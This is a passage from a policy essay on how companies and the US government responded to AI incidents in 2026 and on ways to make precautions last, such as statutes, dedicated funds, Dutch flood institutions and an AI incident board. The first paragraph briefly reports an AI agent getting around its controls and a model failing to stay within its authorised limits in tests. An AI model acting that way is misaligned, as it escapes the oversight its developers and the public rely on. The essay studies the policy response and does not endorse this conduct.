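The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the public a visible example of the threat, and AI companies became more cautious within weeks. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training. In September OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after another agent had got around its controls.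 Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The federal government's response was milder. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. Days earlier Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and at the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. In early October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

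It is hard to tell from the November elections how much the incidents had influenced voters. Candidates on both sides of the spending battle won, and voters had many other issues on their minds.

The order of events cannot prove that governments and companies neglected AI risk until they saw it and then acted. OpenAI's models were becoming much better at hacking in the same months, and the company said in August that it could not rule out that its next model had reached its highest category of cyber risk. It might have paused for that reason even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face. Companies were also facing official investigations and preparing to sell shares, and California's new bills were already before the legislature.

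A firmer conclusion would require comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with companies whose agents had caused no incident. If those companies had become equally cautious, a shared cause such as rising capability would look more likely. If their behaviour had not changed, the incidents would be the better explanation. Internal documents could also help by showing whether a company had planned a pause before July.

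The strongest measures came from the companies, which can reverse them without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did with its pledge. The accord depends on its signatories' goodwill. If *Policy Shock* is a guide, the months after a crisis matter less than whether somebody turns the lessons into rules and institutions before people lose interest.

### Designs meant to last

Legislators can make a precaution harder to abandon by putting it in a statute. Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own, but he would need Congress to repeal a law. Even so, a legislature can leave a statute in force while cutting the budget of the agency that enforces it. In 2004 Congress tried to avoid this by setting aside $5.6 billion for ten years to buy medicines against biological and similar attacks. The promised money helped persuade companies to develop products that had no other buyer, but Congress later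 moved a substantial part of the fund to other health programmes. A fee on developers, like the one that will pay for New York's new AI office, would be somewhat safer because it doesn't compete with schools and hospitals for funding.

Another approach is to choose precautions that also help people now. A hospital that can work without its computers benefits in any power cut, so its managers have a reason to maintain that ability even if no AI ever attacks it. Voters may be more willing to reward help they can see. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez studied a programme that helped households in Mexico City cope with water shortages, and concluded that voters can reward such policies.

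Visible benefits do not always win votes. California gave homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires an immediate benefit by temporarily stopping insurers from dropping them, but *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall effect on support for incumbents. Support rose modestly where few people had lost their insurance before, which suggests that voters judge whether help is sufficient, not merely whether they receive it. Choosing precautions for their popularity is also risky, since the most useful defence against a new pathogen may do nothing for anyone in an ordinary year.

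The Netherlands combines several of these designs. A flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there, and the country has paid for strong defences ever since. A law that took effect in 2012 created a dedicated fund and a commissioner who reports to parliament every year, and officials review the main decisions every six years. A government committee had recommended much of this in 2008, when there had been no recent disaster. But the Dutch have advantages that AI regulators lack. A quarter of their country lies below sea level, schoolchildren learn about the 1953 flood, and engineers can measure the height of a dike.

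The most useful model for AI may be the permanent board that investigates transport accidents in the United States. An AI board would investigate incidents, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it could not ban anything. It could remind people of an incident after newspapers had stopped covering it. It would also address the causation problem, because it could demand internal documents that outsiders never see. But companies and legislators could ignore its advice.

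### Whether precautions should be out of voters' reach

The democratic objection to all these designs is that they make it harder for a new government to change course, when people who live under a rule should be able to get rid of it. If experts fear a catastrophe and voters do not, it isn't obvious that the experts should decide, especially when nobody can reliably estimate the probability. An independent agency can also become attached to an outdated danger or too close to the companies it oversees, and insulating it from voters would make those failings harder to correct.

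One reply is that future people cannot vote, although they would suffer most from a lasting catastrophe. This argument justifies giving their interests some weight, but it does not show which precautions they would want. They would also be worse off if a mistaken restriction prevented a cure for a disease.

Gilens and colleagues' results suggest a different reply. If most voters want prevention but fail to notice it, an agency that keeps preparing through quiet years is doing what they want. But the results also weaken the case for insulating the agency from voters. A government with public support could publicise its precautions instead, and legislators could learn that preparation is more popular than they think. Insulation is most useful when people support a precaution but aren't paying attention to it, and hardest to justify when they have considered the precaution and rejected it.

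How firmly a measure is protected from reversal should also depend on how it affects people. A guaranteed budget for testing models takes little away from voters, but a ban on training them would affect almost everybody, so an expiry date suits it better. The Dutch water boards show that institutions can last while still answering to voters. They are among the oldest public bodies in the country, they raise their own taxes for flood defence, and residents elect most of their members.
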